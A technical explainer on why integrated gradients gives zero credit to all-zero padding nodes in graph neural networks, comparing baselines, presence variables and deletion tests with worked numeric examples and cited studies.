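The equation for features and biases fails in networks that use attention or LayerNorm, as many newer ones do. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) shows that when two parts of a network each satisfy the equation, multiplying them makes the credits add up to twice the output, and dividing one by the other makes the credits add up to zero. For example, the product $x \times x$ is 9 at $x = 3$, but its slope there is 6, so the credit is 3 × 6 = 18.

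Their remedy treats some quantities as constants when calculating gradients, including the attention weights and the number that LayerNorm divides by. The network's predictions don't change, and the credits add up again. Mehri and colleagues tested the correction on image transformers by deleting the parts of each image that a method ranked as most influential. For one version of FullGrad, the correction raised the average score over four datasets from 48.1 to 62.8 (higher is better). IG scored 36.6, and a random ranking scored 26.9.

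Even when the credits add up to the output, they don't show the effect that padding has through attention. In the earlier attention example, a real neighbour with the value 10 had all the weight. Adding a padding node with the value 0 moved 27% of the weight to that node and lowered the weighted average from 10 to 7.3. With the weights held constant, the neighbour gets a credit of 0.73 × 10 = 7.3 and the padding node gets 0.27 × 0 = 0. These add up to 7.3, but the loss of 2.7 appears only as a smaller credit for the neighbour, just as it does under a mean readout.

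### Averaging scores over padding nodes

Padding can distort an explanation again after IG has finished. Researchers often average a feature's scores over all the nodes of a graph to measure its overall importance. If the average includes padding nodes, their zero scores pull it toward zero.

In the four-node example with a sum readout, the scores are 2, 4, 0 and 0. Their average is 1.5, compared with 3 for the real nodes alone, so padding halves the feature's reported importance without changing either real node's score. With a mean readout, padding halves the importance twice. The network first halves the real nodes' scores to 0.5 and 1, and averaging over all four nodes then gives 0.375, a quarter of the 1.5 that the unpadded graph would give. Averaging over the real nodes alone would undo only the second halving.

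Renner and colleagues use this kind of average in their study of football. For each feature, they average the absolute IG scores over all the nodes in a graph, and then over all the moments in a given phase of play. They then rescale the results so that the features' shares add up to 100%. Horizontal position, for instance, gets 40.1% when a team is defending high up the pitch. The graph normally has 23 nodes, for 22 players and the ball, and has fewer when a player has been sent off, so padding doesn't dilute these figures. If the software kept a blank row for that player and the row scored zero, the averages for those moments would be about 4% smaller.

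Rescaling to 100% removes the dilution within a single graph, where padding shrinks every feature's average by the same factor, but not across graphs with different amounts of padding. Suppose software pads two graphs to ten nodes. The first has two real nodes, which each score 3 on feature A and 0 on feature B. The second has eight real nodes, which each score 0 on A and 3 on B. If we average over the real nodes of each graph and then over the two graphs, each feature gets 50%. If we average over all ten rows of each graph instead, A gets 20% and B gets 80%, because larger graphs get more weight. That may be sensible, but it will mislead a reader who expects every graph to count equally.

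Some explanation methods include such an average in their own formula, where users are less likely to notice it. *GraphGrad-CAM++*, which *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (2020) describes, gives each feature of a hidden layer a weight based on its slopes, averaged over the nodes:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{n=1}^{|V|} \alpha_{n,k}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial H_{n,k}}$$

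Here $|V|$ is the number of nodes, $H_{n,k}$ is the value of hidden feature $k$ at node $n$, $y$ is the output for the predicted class, and $\alpha_{n,k}$ is an additional weight for each node. If $|V|$ counts padding nodes that contribute nothing to the sum, every $w_k$ shrinks, and so does the importance of the real nodes. If the padding nodes have nonzero slopes, as in the four-node example, they also contribute to the sum and can change which hidden features get the most weight.

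## Replacing the zero baseline

An all-zero padding node scores zero under an all-zero baseline because the two values are the same. Most other baselines give padding a nonzero score, but that score is based on comparing the padding node with some other kind of node, so it may not match the effect of deleting the padding node.

### Average features

In their football study, Renner and colleagues set every node's baseline to the average features of all nodes in their validation data. A feature's score is then forced to zero if its value equals the average, and a feature with the value 0 can get a nonzero score unless the average is also 0.

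The average node may not resemble any real one. A full graph in that study has 11 attackers, 11 defenders and a ball, and three indicator features record which of these each node is, so the average node is about 48% attacker, 48% defender and 4% ball. The ball indicator is 1 for the ball and 0 for a player, which puts the ball 0.96 from the average and a player 0.04 from it. With the same slope, this indicator's score would be 22 times as large in magnitude for the ball as for a player.

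Renner and colleagues give a similar warning about another part of their analysis. They divide the credit between a summary of the graph and a summary of who has possession and whether the ball is in play, again with averages as the baseline. Because IG multiplies slopes by distances, the summary that lies further from its average during a phase of play tends to get more credit for that phase. The graph summary received between 36.1% and 68.8% of the credit, depending on the phase. Renner and colleagues interpret these figures as how much the model relies on each summary relative to the other under this baseline, not as how much unique information each summary carries.

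### An average baseline in the four-node example

In the four-node example, the real nodes have the features 1 and 2, so their average is 1.5. If the baseline gives all four nodes this value, every encoded value is 2 × 1.5 + 1 = 4, and the baseline output is 4 under the mean readout and 16 under the sum.

Under the mean, each node's slope is 0.5. The real nodes score (1 − 1.5) × 0.5 = −0.25 and (2 − 1.5) × 0.5 = 0.25, and each padding node scores (0 − 1.5) × 0.5 = −0.75. Deleting both padding nodes would raise the output from 2.5 to 4, so their presence lowers it by 1.5, or 0.75 each, which matches their scores.

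This result is partly luck. Four average nodes happen to give the same output as the two real nodes alone because the encoding is a straight line in this range. With a baseline of 1, each padding node would score −0.5. If the software included the padding zeros in the average, the baseline would be 0.75 and each padding node would score −0.375.

Under the sum, the average-node baseline no longer happens to work. Every slope is 2, so the real nodes score −1 and 1, and each padding node scores (0 − 1.5) × 2 = −3, even though the padding adds 2 to the output. The padding scores have the wrong sign because they measure the effect of leaving a slot blank instead of filling it with an average node, whereas deletion removes the slot.

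### Distant, blurred and random baselines

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* examines several alternatives for images. One is the maximum distance baseline, which gives each pixel the valid value farthest from its actual one. No pixel can then equal its baseline, so a zero score can only come from the gradients. But this baseline no longer represents missing information, because it contains a lot of information about the original picture: it is light where the picture is dark and vice versa.

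If the valid range in the four-node example is 0 to 2, the padding nodes get a baseline of 2. They then score −1 each under the mean and −4 each under the sum. Both scores are further from the effect of deletion than those from the average baseline.

A blurred copy of the image represents missing information more naturally, but pixels that resemble their neighbours receive low attribution scores. The equivalent for a graph would be to average each node's features with those of its neighbours. An unconnected padding node has no neighbours, so blurring would leave it at zero and its score would still be zero.

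Random noise is another option. A single random baseline may happen to fall close to a pixel's actual value, and that pixel then gets almost no score. The natural solution is to average the scores over many baselines, which leads to a method called expected gradients:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

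The method repeatedly draws a baseline $x'$ from a distribution $D$, often the training data, and a random position $\alpha$ on the line from that baseline to the input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the baseline, then averages the results. No single input value forces a zero score any more, but the contributions from different baselines can still cancel.

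If the slopes are constant, the average score is the slope times the input's distance from the average baseline. In the four-node example, drawing each node's baseline from 1 and 2 with equal probability therefore gives each padding node an average score of −0.75 under the mean and −3 under the sum, the same as the fixed baseline of 1.5. Noise centred on the input is a worse baseline because it falls above and below the input equally often, so with constant slopes every feature's average score tends to zero, for real nodes and padding alike.

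Baselines drawn from training data can give identical padding nodes different scores depending on their row, a problem that pictures of equal size don't have. Suppose software pads all the training graphs to ten rows and draws baselines from them. Integrated Gradients then compares a padding node in row 7 with whatever the training graphs have in row 7. If 80% of them have a real node there but only 20% have one in row 10, and real nodes have an average feature value of 1.5, the average baseline is 1.2 in row 7 and 0.3 in row 10. With a slope of 2, a padding node in row 7 scores −2.4 and an identical one in row 10 scores −0.6.

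*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also tested its baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images. It replaced the highest-scoring pixels with average or blurred values and recorded how quickly the output for the correct class fell. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise beat most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test used blurring, which suggests that such tests favour a baseline that represents absence in the same way as the test. When the test instead replaced a box around the centre of the highlighted area, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores.

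Expected gradients also needs more samples than ordinary IG to satisfy completeness equally well. According to the article, it is a matter of judgement whether avoiding blindness to one colour justifies the extra samples.

### Averages of similar nodes

An average over all nodes can differ from what is normal for a particular type of node. *Interpretable Retinal Disease Prediction Using Biology-Informed Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (Lux, Berger and colleagues, 2025) predicts the stage of diabetic eye disease from graphs of the retina. The nodes are segments of blood vessels, the areas between the smallest vessels, and a vessel-free zone at the centre. To explain a prediction, the paper gives each node its own baseline, the average of the $k$ nearest nodes of the same type in the training images.

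The baseline depends on a feature's type and location because the density of small vessels changes with distance from the centre, so a gap that is normal in one place may be a sign of disease in another. A feature with a forced zero under this baseline is typical for its type and location, which is information a doctor can use.

Padding doesn't fit into this scheme, because a padding node has no anatomical type or location. If the software treated padding as a type of its own, the nearest nodes of that type would all contain only zeros, so the baseline and the score would again be zero.

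Lux and colleagues standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a value of 0 means "average" rather than "absent". If software added all-zero padding nodes after this step, each would have the features of an average vessel.

### A learned marker for missing information

Another option is to train the network to represent missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) does this with the language model Steerling-8B. During training, a special marker replaces a varying share of the words and word fragments, from none to all, and the model learns to restore the originals. It therefore learns a representation of "no information at this position", and inputs with some words replaced by the marker are the kind it saw in training.

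If IG uses this marker as its baseline, no actual word is forced to have a zero score. The points on the line between the baseline and the input are still mixtures of the marker and a word, which don't occur in training.

A graph network could learn a similar marker if its training hid the features of randomly chosen atoms. But the marker would represent an atom of unknown type, so a padding node's score would compare an empty slot with an unknown atom. The readout would combine ten nodes at both the baseline and the input.

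### A test in which zero did well

A learned marker isn't always the better baseline. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) used integrated gradients to explain a model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the pursuit of goals. They compared four baselines: all zeros, the mask marker, the padding marker, and the average of all the model's word embeddings. Their samples were 1,600 tweets about COVID-19, 1,500 sentences from film reviews, 1,335 sentences from stories about verbal aggression, and 300 very short tweets.

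For each text, they ran IG with 300 steps. They then removed the words with the largest scores to see how much the output changed, and kept only those words to see how close the output stayed to the original. The differences between baselines were small, with zero, padding and average practically tied on both tests and the mask marker significantly worse. The model, a version of RoBERTa, was originally trained on masked text, but its later training on agency may have weakened what it had learned about the marker.

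Aghababaei and colleagues chose the all-zero baseline after two further comparisons. It gave outputs closest to zero for texts of nearly every length, except between about 10 and 20 tokens. It also satisfied completeness almost as well as the mask marker, while the padding and average baselines had larger errors. Using more than 300 steps brought little improvement, and with 300 steps IG took about 0.45 seconds per short text.

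This is good evidence for zero as a baseline for words. No word has an all-zero embedding, so no word equals the baseline, whereas an all-zero padding node in a graph always does. The study provides no evidence about padding, because Aghababaei and colleagues copied each text's padding markers into its baseline so that the markers would score zero.

### Paths through the graph

Simpson and colleagues object to straight lines between feature values and replace the path as well as the baseline. Their method, graph-based integrated gradients, explains the prediction for a single node. It starts at a node as far away as possible and walks to the node in question along the shortest paths in the graph:

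$$\mathrm{GBIG}_j = \sum_{\gamma} \frac{1}{|\gamma|} \sum_{i} \left[X(\gamma_{i+1}) - X(\gamma_i)\right]_j \frac{\partial F(X(\gamma_i), A)}{\partial x_j}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a shortest path, $|\gamma|$ is its length, and $X(\gamma_i)$ is the feature vector of the $i$-th node on it. At each step, the method multiplies the change in feature $j$ between consecutive nodes by a slope. If several nodes are equally far away, the method picks the one whose paths run through the best-connected nodes.

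Every point on the path is now a real node, so no half-carbon atoms occur. But some scores are still forced to zero, now for entries that stay constant along the path. If every atom on the path is carbon, the carbon entry is always 1 and scores zero, however much the prediction depends on it.

The method also does not satisfy ordinary completeness. Simpson and colleagues prove a weaker version, in which the scores add up to the change in output summed over all the paths. With two shortest paths, the total is twice the difference in output between the endpoints. Their proof leaves out the division by $|\gamma|$, which would reduce the total.

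They tested the method on four artificial datasets where they knew which pattern of nodes determined the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the highlighted nodes and the true pattern was 0.10 to 0.23 with their method and never more than 0.02 with zero-baseline IG. In a second test, they set the features of the highlighted nodes to zero and measured how far the prediction fell. It fell by 0.01 to 0.06 on average with their method, but rose by 0.04 to 0.18 with zero-baseline IG.

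In the second test, the new method again beat IG with a zero baseline on three citation datasets. IG with a noisy copy of the input as its baseline was slightly ahead on Cora (0.0079 to 0.0067). That version had found none of the true patterns in the artificial data, so doing well on this test doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right nodes.

None of this helps with padding. An unconnected padding node has no path to any other node, so the method never reaches it. The second test can't detect its influence either, since setting its features to zero changes nothing.

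### Training the network to be neutral

It is also possible to keep the zero baseline and change the network, so that a blank graph gives an uninformative prediction. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* did this with batches of 33 ordinary and 66 blank molecules, half of the blanks labelled 1 and half 0. If the network outputs $p$ for the blank molecule, its average loss on the 66 blanks, using the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, is

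$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - p)$$

This is smallest at $p = 0.5$, midway between a confident yes and a confident no. Although blanks made up two thirds of every batch, the networks classified new molecules almost perfectly.

Yamamoto, Cockburn and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the rules of cell coordination in live tissues*, used a separate loss term instead. Their network predicts whether a skin cell will divide, leave its layer or do neither. Its nodes are cells at successive times, and its edges connect neighbouring cells and link each cell to its own past and future. After each ordinary training step, they fed in the same graph with all its features set to zero and minimised

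$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{f}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(p^{f}_{n} - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of cells to predict and $p^f_n$ is the probability that the network gives to fate $f$ for cell $n$ in the blank graph. The term is zero when all three fates get a probability of one third. The network learned to be approximately neutral on blank graphs, and its accuracy on real ones didn't suffer.

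A neutral baseline makes the scores easier to read, because they now account for the difference between "don't know" and the actual prediction. However, padding still gets a score of zero. Training changes the baseline output $F(x')$ and the slopes, but the difference between an all-zero padding feature and its baseline is still 0 − 0. Padding can also still change the prediction, as in the four-node network without biases.

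In the same study, Yamamoto and colleagues also trained a version of their network with every feature set to zero, leaving only the connections between cells. Even without features, it predicted the cells' fates significantly better than chance. Hiding the number of neighbours made little difference, which suggests that the network used other patterns, such as the time since a cell's last division.

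IG with an all-zero baseline would give every cell in that network a score of zero, since all the inputs equal the baseline, but the predictions still depend on which cells exist and how they connect. The cells are real and their connections are informative, so the result doesn't measure the effect of padding, though it does come from a trained network and real data. Training a network to output one third for every blank graph removes this dependence, but only when all the features are blank.

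### A variable for presence

All the baselines so far keep the padding nodes in the graph. To score a node's presence, the calculation needs a number that represents it. Let $p_i$ be 1 if node $i$ is in the graph and 0 if it isn't. The two readouts in the four-node example become

$$F_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i h_i}{\sum_i p_i}, \qquad F_{\text{sum}} = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

These are the masked readouts from earlier, except that the mask can now take values between 0 and 1. All features keep their actual values and the real nodes stay fully present, while IG varies the two padding nodes' presence from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1.

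The real nodes have the encoded values 3 and 5, and each padding node has the value 1. Under the mean, the output is

$$F_{\text{mean}} = \frac{8 + p_3 + p_4}{2 + p_3 + p_4}$$

and its slope with respect to either padding node's presence is $-6/(2 + p_3 + p_4)^2$. Both presences equal $\alpha$ along the line, so each padding node scores

$$(1 - 0) \times \int_0^1 \frac{-6}{(2 + 2\alpha)^2}\, d\alpha = -0.75$$

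Under the sum, the output is $8 + p_3 + p_4$. The slope is 1 everywhere, so each padding node scores +1. Both results match deleting the padding nodes, which changes the output by 1.5 under the mean and by 2 under the sum.

In any network where a presence of 0 has the same effect as deletion, completeness guarantees that the presence scores add up to the output with padding minus the output without it. A network meets this condition only if the presence variable enters every step that mixes or counts nodes, as a mask does.

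An attention layer, for example, can multiply each node's exponential $e^{s_j}$ by $p_j$ before computing the weights. In the earlier case of a real neighbour with the value 10 and one padding node, the output is $10e/(e + p)$. It falls from 10 to 7.3 as the padding node's $p$ rises from 0 to 1, so the padding node scores −2.7, compared with 0 when the attention weights were held constant.

For a maximum readout, where a mask sets values to $-\infty$, the software can add $\ln p$ to the node's value, since $\ln p$ tends to $-\infty$ as $p$ approaches 0. In the earlier example with real values of −3 and −1 and a padding value of 0, the maximum stays at −1 until $p$ reaches about 0.37, then rises to 0 at $p = 1$. The padding node scores +1, which again equals the effect of its presence.

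### The order of features and presence

Together, the presence scores and ordinary IG scores can explain the whole prediction. First, the real nodes' features rise from zero in the graph without padding. Then the padding nodes are added with those features in place. The table compares this two-step approach with the two fixed baselines.

| Calculation | Mean: real nodes | Mean: each padding node | Sum: real nodes | Sum: each padding node |
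|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero baseline | 0.5 and 1 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| Baseline of 1.5 | −0.25 and 0.25 | −0.75 | −1 and 1 | −3 |
| Features first, then padding | 1 and 2 | −0.75 | 2 and 4 | +1 |

In the last row, the real nodes get the scores they would have without padding, and the padding gets a score for its own effect. These scores and the output for two blank nodes add up to the prediction. The total is 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5 for the mean readout and 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 for the sum readout.

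The order matters under the mean. If the padding appears first, it joins two real nodes that are still blank and have the same encoded value. The mean doesn't change, so the padding scores 0 and the real nodes' scores drop to 0.5 and 1, as with the all-zero baseline. If features and presence rise together, each padding node scores about −0.29. The chemist's question is about adding blank nodes to an actual molecule, which matches only the order where the real nodes' features come before the padding.

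### Scores for edges

Methods that score edges already use numbers of this kind. *Interpreting nodes and edges with saliency maps in GCN*, a tutorial for the graph learning library StellarGraph, explains the classification of one paper in a network of 2,708 papers linked by citations. It moves every entry of the adjacency matrix from 0 to its actual value in 50 steps. Of more than seven million entries, 210 get a nonzero score, which matches the number of real links in the paper's neighbourhood.

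The tutorial presents this count as a sanity check, but the missing links, like padding, score zero because their value is 0 in both the baseline and the input. Adding a missing link could still change the classification.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, needed scores for missing edges because they were looking for small changes to a graph that would fool a network. They therefore used two baselines, an adjacency matrix of zeros for existing edges and one of ones for missing edges:

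$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} \approx \begin{cases} (A_{ij} - 0) \times \text{average slope between the empty and the actual graph} & \text{to remove an edge} \\ (1 - A_{ij}) \times \text{average slope between the actual and the full graph} & \text{to add an edge} \end{cases}$$

An existing edge has $A_{ij} = 1$ and a missing one has $A_{ij} = 0$, so each differs from its baseline by 1 and neither is forced to score zero. The presence variable treats padding similarly, using a baseline in which the node's status is the opposite of its status in the input. The drawback of Wu and colleagues' approach is that the path leads to a graph in which every node is connected to every other, which would mean over 3.6 million links for the 2,708 papers.

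Edge gates, which multiply each message by a number between 0 and 1, come closest to the presence variable. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* adds a refinement. When its method closes a gate, it replaces the message $m$ with a learned substitute $b$:

$$\tilde{m} = z\,m + (1 - z)\,b$$

where $z$ is 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one. The paper does this because some edges matter only for normalisation, and a network can become unstable when nodes suddenly have fewer neighbours than in training. The substitute keeps the number of messages the same. That is sensible for finding out which messages carry information, but it would defeat the purpose for padding, where a change in the count is often the whole effect.

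### Half-present nodes

Between its two endpoints, the path of the presence variable passes through graphs whose padding nodes are partly present. Such graphs don't exist, and the network was never trained on one. Partly present nodes could disturb the gradients, as partly present edges did in the paper on edge masking.

The half-present graphs can distort how the total is divided among the nodes. They don't affect the total itself, at least if the steps are fine enough, because completeness makes it equal to the difference between the outputs for two whole graphs. If the padding nodes are identical and have the same connections, symmetry gives them equal shares, and subtracting the two outputs and dividing by the number of padding nodes gives the same result as the integral with less computation.

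If the nodes differ, their scores can depend on how many times the software applies the mask. Programs often apply the same mask several times, as PRIM does after every LayerNorm. Repeating the mask doesn't change the result for a node that is fully present or fully absent, because 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0, but a half-present node counts as ½ after one mask and ¼ after two. Suppose two nodes raise the output by 1 only if both are present, and the program masks the first node twice and the second once. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the fractions of the nodes that are present, the effect is $p_1^2 p_2$, and the nodes score ⅔ and ⅓. With one mask each, they would score ½ each, although the two programs give the same output for every graph that can occur.

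Adding whole nodes one at a time avoids the problem. In the four-node example with a mean readout, the first padding node lowers the output from 4 to 3, and the second lowers it to 2.5. Averaged over both orders, each node gets (−1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.75, the same as before. The number of orders grows quickly when nodes differ, but identical padding nodes need only one network run for each possible count. The chemist's four padding nodes therefore need five runs, with zero to four nodes added.

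## Testing whether a zero-scored node matters

A presence variable requires changes inside the network. Most users can learn nearly as much by running the unmodified network on a changed graph. In the four-node example, the real nodes have the encoded values 3 and 5, and each padding node has the value 1. With a mean readout and $k$ padding nodes, the output is

$$\frac{8 + k}{2 + k}$$

This is 4 without padding, 2.5 with two padding nodes and 1.6 with eight, but IG with an all-zero baseline always gives the padding a score of zero. The table shows the results different tests would give, starting from the graph with two padding nodes.

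| Test | Mean readout (output 2.5) | Sum readout (output 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete both padding nodes | 4 | 8 |
| Add six more padding nodes | 1.6 | 16 |
| Raise one padding node's feature from 0 to 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Take the gradient at a padding node's feature | Slope of 0.5 | Slope of 2 |
| Cut the padding nodes' edges (there are none) | 2.5 | 10 |
| Set the padding nodes' features to zero | 2.5 | 10 |

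The last test is a common way to "remove" a feature, but it can't detect anything here because the features are already zero.

### Deleting padding and adding more

Deletion is the most direct test of presence influence. It is best to delete all the padding nodes at once, because deleting one may change nothing while another remains. Suppose a maximum readout takes two real nodes with values −3 and −1 and two padding nodes with value 0. Deleting one padding node leaves the maximum at 0, but deleting both lowers it to −1.

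Testing a single graph isn't enough, because padding at 0 would have no effect on the same readout if any real value were positive. It helps to test many graphs and record both how far the output moves and how often the decision changes. Very small movements may be rounding errors. Duarte, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *FAIR AI Models in High Energy Physics* that the order and precision of a network's calculations can affect its output. If the network is supposed to ignore node order, shuffling the nodes shows roughly how large these errors are.

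Some software requires a fixed number of nodes, which rules out deletion. If it pads to the largest graph in a batch, the user can add padding by batching the molecule with a larger one. But this test can miss an effect. In the maximum example, a third padding node changes nothing. In the four-node example with a mean readout, the first two padding nodes lower the output by 1.5, but the next six lower it by only 0.9.

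### Changing features and cutting edges

Changing a padding node's features tests feature influence. The gradient is the version of this test that takes the least compute, but it covers only tiny changes. If the encoding were $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, the slope at a padding node would be 0, yet raising its feature from 0 to 1 would raise its encoded value from 0 to 1. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, a feature of 0 is at the kink, where common software returns a slope of 0.

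Cutting a node's edges while leaving it in the readout helps locate the node's effect. In the earlier graph convolutional example, two real nodes and two fully connected padding nodes all ended up at 1.5. If the user cuts the padding nodes' edges, the real nodes end up at 3 and the padding nodes stay at 0.

| Readout | Padding connected | Padding disconnected | Padding deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
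| Mean | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Maximum | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With the maximum, the padding affects the output through its edges, so cutting them restores the correct output. With the mean, cutting the edges changes nothing because the readout still divides by four, so a user who tried only this test would wrongly conclude that the padding had no effect.

### Networks that have never seen an unpadded graph

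Deleting a node may change the output simply because the network was never trained on graphs like the one that remains. Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024) raise this problem for deletion tests in general in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*. For example, suppose the software padded every training graph to ten nodes. If padding nodes stay at zero, the mean readout for a six-atom molecule is 60% of the mean over its real atoms, and the later layers have learned to work with values of that size. Deleting the padding raises the readout by two thirds, perhaps beyond anything that occurred in training.

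If changing the padding changes the output, this network's prediction depends on the padding, even if the new graph is unlike the training graphs. But the change doesn't show that the padding carries useful information. To test that, one can train a second network without padding and compare its accuracy with the first.

The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose every graph has two real nodes and two padding nodes, with encoded values as in the four-node example. The padded mean is then half the unpadded mean plus 0.5. A network trained without padding could classify a molecule as toxic if the mean is above 3, and one trained with padding could use a threshold of 2. Both would give the same result for every graph, so the padding is unnecessary. But if the real nodes have encoded values 2 and 3, deleting the padding from the second network's input raises the mean from 1.75 to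 2.5 and changes the classification to toxic.

Rezaei and colleagues also warn that retraining is more informative when it succeeds. If the new network predicts well, the remaining information was sufficient, but if it predicts badly, the information may have been insufficient or the training may have failed for another reason. The new network may also solve the task differently from the original. In one of their experiments, the edges that an explanation method picked out for one type of graph network were more useful for retraining another type.

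### Retraining with and without isolated nodes

In the same study, Rezaei and colleagues experimented with nodes that, like padding nodes, have no edges. To test explanation methods, they kept only the edges that a method ranked highest, trained a new network on these reduced graphs, and tested it on the original ones. Removing edges left many nodes isolated, so they compared training with and without those nodes.

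Two of the datasets had node features. MUTAG contains 188 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, and ENZYMES contains 600 proteins in six classes. The paper reports that when few edges remained, removing the isolated nodes lowered accuracy from 65% to 17% on MUTAG and from 85% to 65% on ENZYMES. The dataset names are probably swapped, because random guessing gives 17% with six classes and MUTAG has only two. Either way, accuracy fell by 48 percentage points on one dataset and 20 on the other.

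Unlike all-zero padding, these nodes had informative features, such as atom type, so a network could learn from them without any edges. Deleting them is also a harsh test when few edges remain, because it removes most of the graph.

The nodes in two other datasets, discussion threads from Reddit and a set of artificial graphs, have no features, so they are closer to padding. Removing isolated nodes from these datasets made no significant difference to accuracy after retraining. But the threshold example shows that padding can change a trained network's predictions even when retraining without it doesn't reduce accuracy.

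### Zero padding in image networks

Many image networks add zeros around the edge of the picture in each layer to keep it from shrinking. IG gives these zeros no score because they aren't input features. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) looked for filters (small pattern detectors) that recognise this border. To distinguish these filters from ordinary edge detectors, they compared each filter's responses at the border with its most extreme responses elsewhere. About 2% of the filters in three popular networks reacted distinctively to padding, including 81 in ResNet-50.

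They then changed the padding for those 81 filters only, replacing the zeros with a mirror image of the nearby part of the picture. The network's average predicted probability shifted by more than 5% for 210 of its 1,000 classes. It rose by 10% for "cheetah" and fell by 9% for "drum". As a control, they made the same change to 81 other filters in the same layers, and most classes' probabilities hardly shifted. This partly answers the objection about unfamiliar inputs, since the control filters also received padding they hadn't been trained with.

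The effect on decisions was much smaller. Among the 5,000 images whose outputs changed most, only 67 got a different label.

The experiment shows that training can produce parts of a network that detect constant zeros, and that these parts can shift the network's confidence, usually without changing its predictions. The figures don't apply to graphs, because an image's border indicates location, while the amount of padding in a graph indicates size.

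### Absent tracks in a particle-physics network

Duarte and colleagues studied a graph network whose input does contain padding. The network is used to identify jets, or sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, that come from a Higgs boson decaying into bottom quarks. Each jet has a fixed number of slots for particle tracks, and empty slots contain zeros. Every slot exchanges messages with every other slot, and the network adds up the resulting values. Empty slots could therefore affect the prediction if the network turns their zeros into other numbers.

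One feature, track quality, is 0 for absent tracks. Setting it to 0 for every track made the trained network much worse at telling Higgs jets from other jets, even though the feature's values are distributed almost identically in the two. Duarte and colleagues then retrained the network without this feature and 16 others, and it did about as well as before. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random Higgs jet above a random other jet, was 99.00%, compared with 99.02% for the original.

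The trained network depended on a feature it didn't need. Some of the damage may also come from unfamiliar inputs, because a real track with a quality of 0 is marked as absent but has the measurements of a present one.

The study also supports testing padding nodes together. When Duarte and colleagues set 33 features to zero one at a time, each change lowered the AUC by less than 1%. Setting all 33 to zero at once lowered it to 80.49%.

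None of this measures the influence of the absent tracks, because setting a feature to zero doesn't change an absent track, and Duarte and colleagues didn't try deleting the empty slots. They also explained the network with a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs.

### IG on networks with known rules

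Researchers who build a network by hand know which nodes it needs and can check an explanation against them. Matuszek and colleagues did this with their 14 molecule networks, each of which detects one group of atoms, or motif. With the better of their two readouts, IG ranked all the motif atoms above all other atoms in every molecule tested for 11 of the networks. For the other three, it did so in 7,621 of 7,660 molecules (Pattern 1), 964 of 1,137 (Pattern 4), and 29 of 31 (Pattern 5).

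The errors analysed are the reverse of the padding problem, because IG assigned credit to atoms that the network did not need. In one molecule containing Pattern 4, a carbon atom outside the motif scored higher than two atoms inside it, although deleting that carbon does not change the prediction.

The cause is that IG fades in all the atoms together. A nitrogen in this molecule has four carbon neighbours, including the one outside the motif. Each neighbour's message is a product of three numbers, one each for the sender, the receiver and the bond. At point $\alpha$ on the path, all three equal $\alpha$, and the nitrogen computes

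$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$$

The signal stays at 0 until $\alpha$ is about 0.91 and then rises to 1. During the rise, strengthening any of the four carbons strengthens the signal, so even the unnecessary one gets some credit. If that carbon is deleted, the part of the network that handles nitrogens with three carbon neighbours detects the motif instead.

IG's accuracy can also depend on parts of a network that don't affect its predictions on real molecules. Matuszek and colleagues built a second network for Pattern 12, with extra layers that only pass signals along. IG ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules with the first network, but in only 7.6% of them with the second. The two networks agree on real molecules but differ on the intermediate inputs along IG's path from the baseline to the molecule.

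The 14 main networks can't reveal the padding problem, because in them an all-zero node has the same effect as no node. Messages are products, so an all-zero node can send and receive only zeros, and the networks have no positive biases to activate it. An IG score of zero for padding would be correct in these networks.

### An indispensable atom with no credit

Matuszek and colleagues also built a more conventional network that comes closer to a direct test. The network checks whether a molecule contains both a fluorine atom bonded to another atom and a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen. It first converts each atom into a list of five numbers, and all five are zero for oxygen. IG gives the oxygen no credit, but the oxygen is still essential because the network detects the carbon–oxygen pair at that atom, where the signals from the carbon and the double bond arrive.

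Acetyl fluoride has two carbons, one oxygen and one fluorine, plus hydrogens, which the network doesn't treat as nodes. With the published weights, the network's output for it is 0.503, just above the threshold of 0.5. Setting the oxygen's features to zero leaves the output at 0.503, but deleting the oxygen lowers it to about 0.15.

The oxygen's zero score has a slightly different cause from padding's. The original input has a 1 in the slot for oxygen, so the feature differs from its baseline. But the network converts this 1 into zeros, so its slope is zero and the score is 1 × 0 = 0. After the conversion, the oxygen is an all-zero node in both the input and the baseline, like padding. Unlike most padding, it is bonded to another atom.

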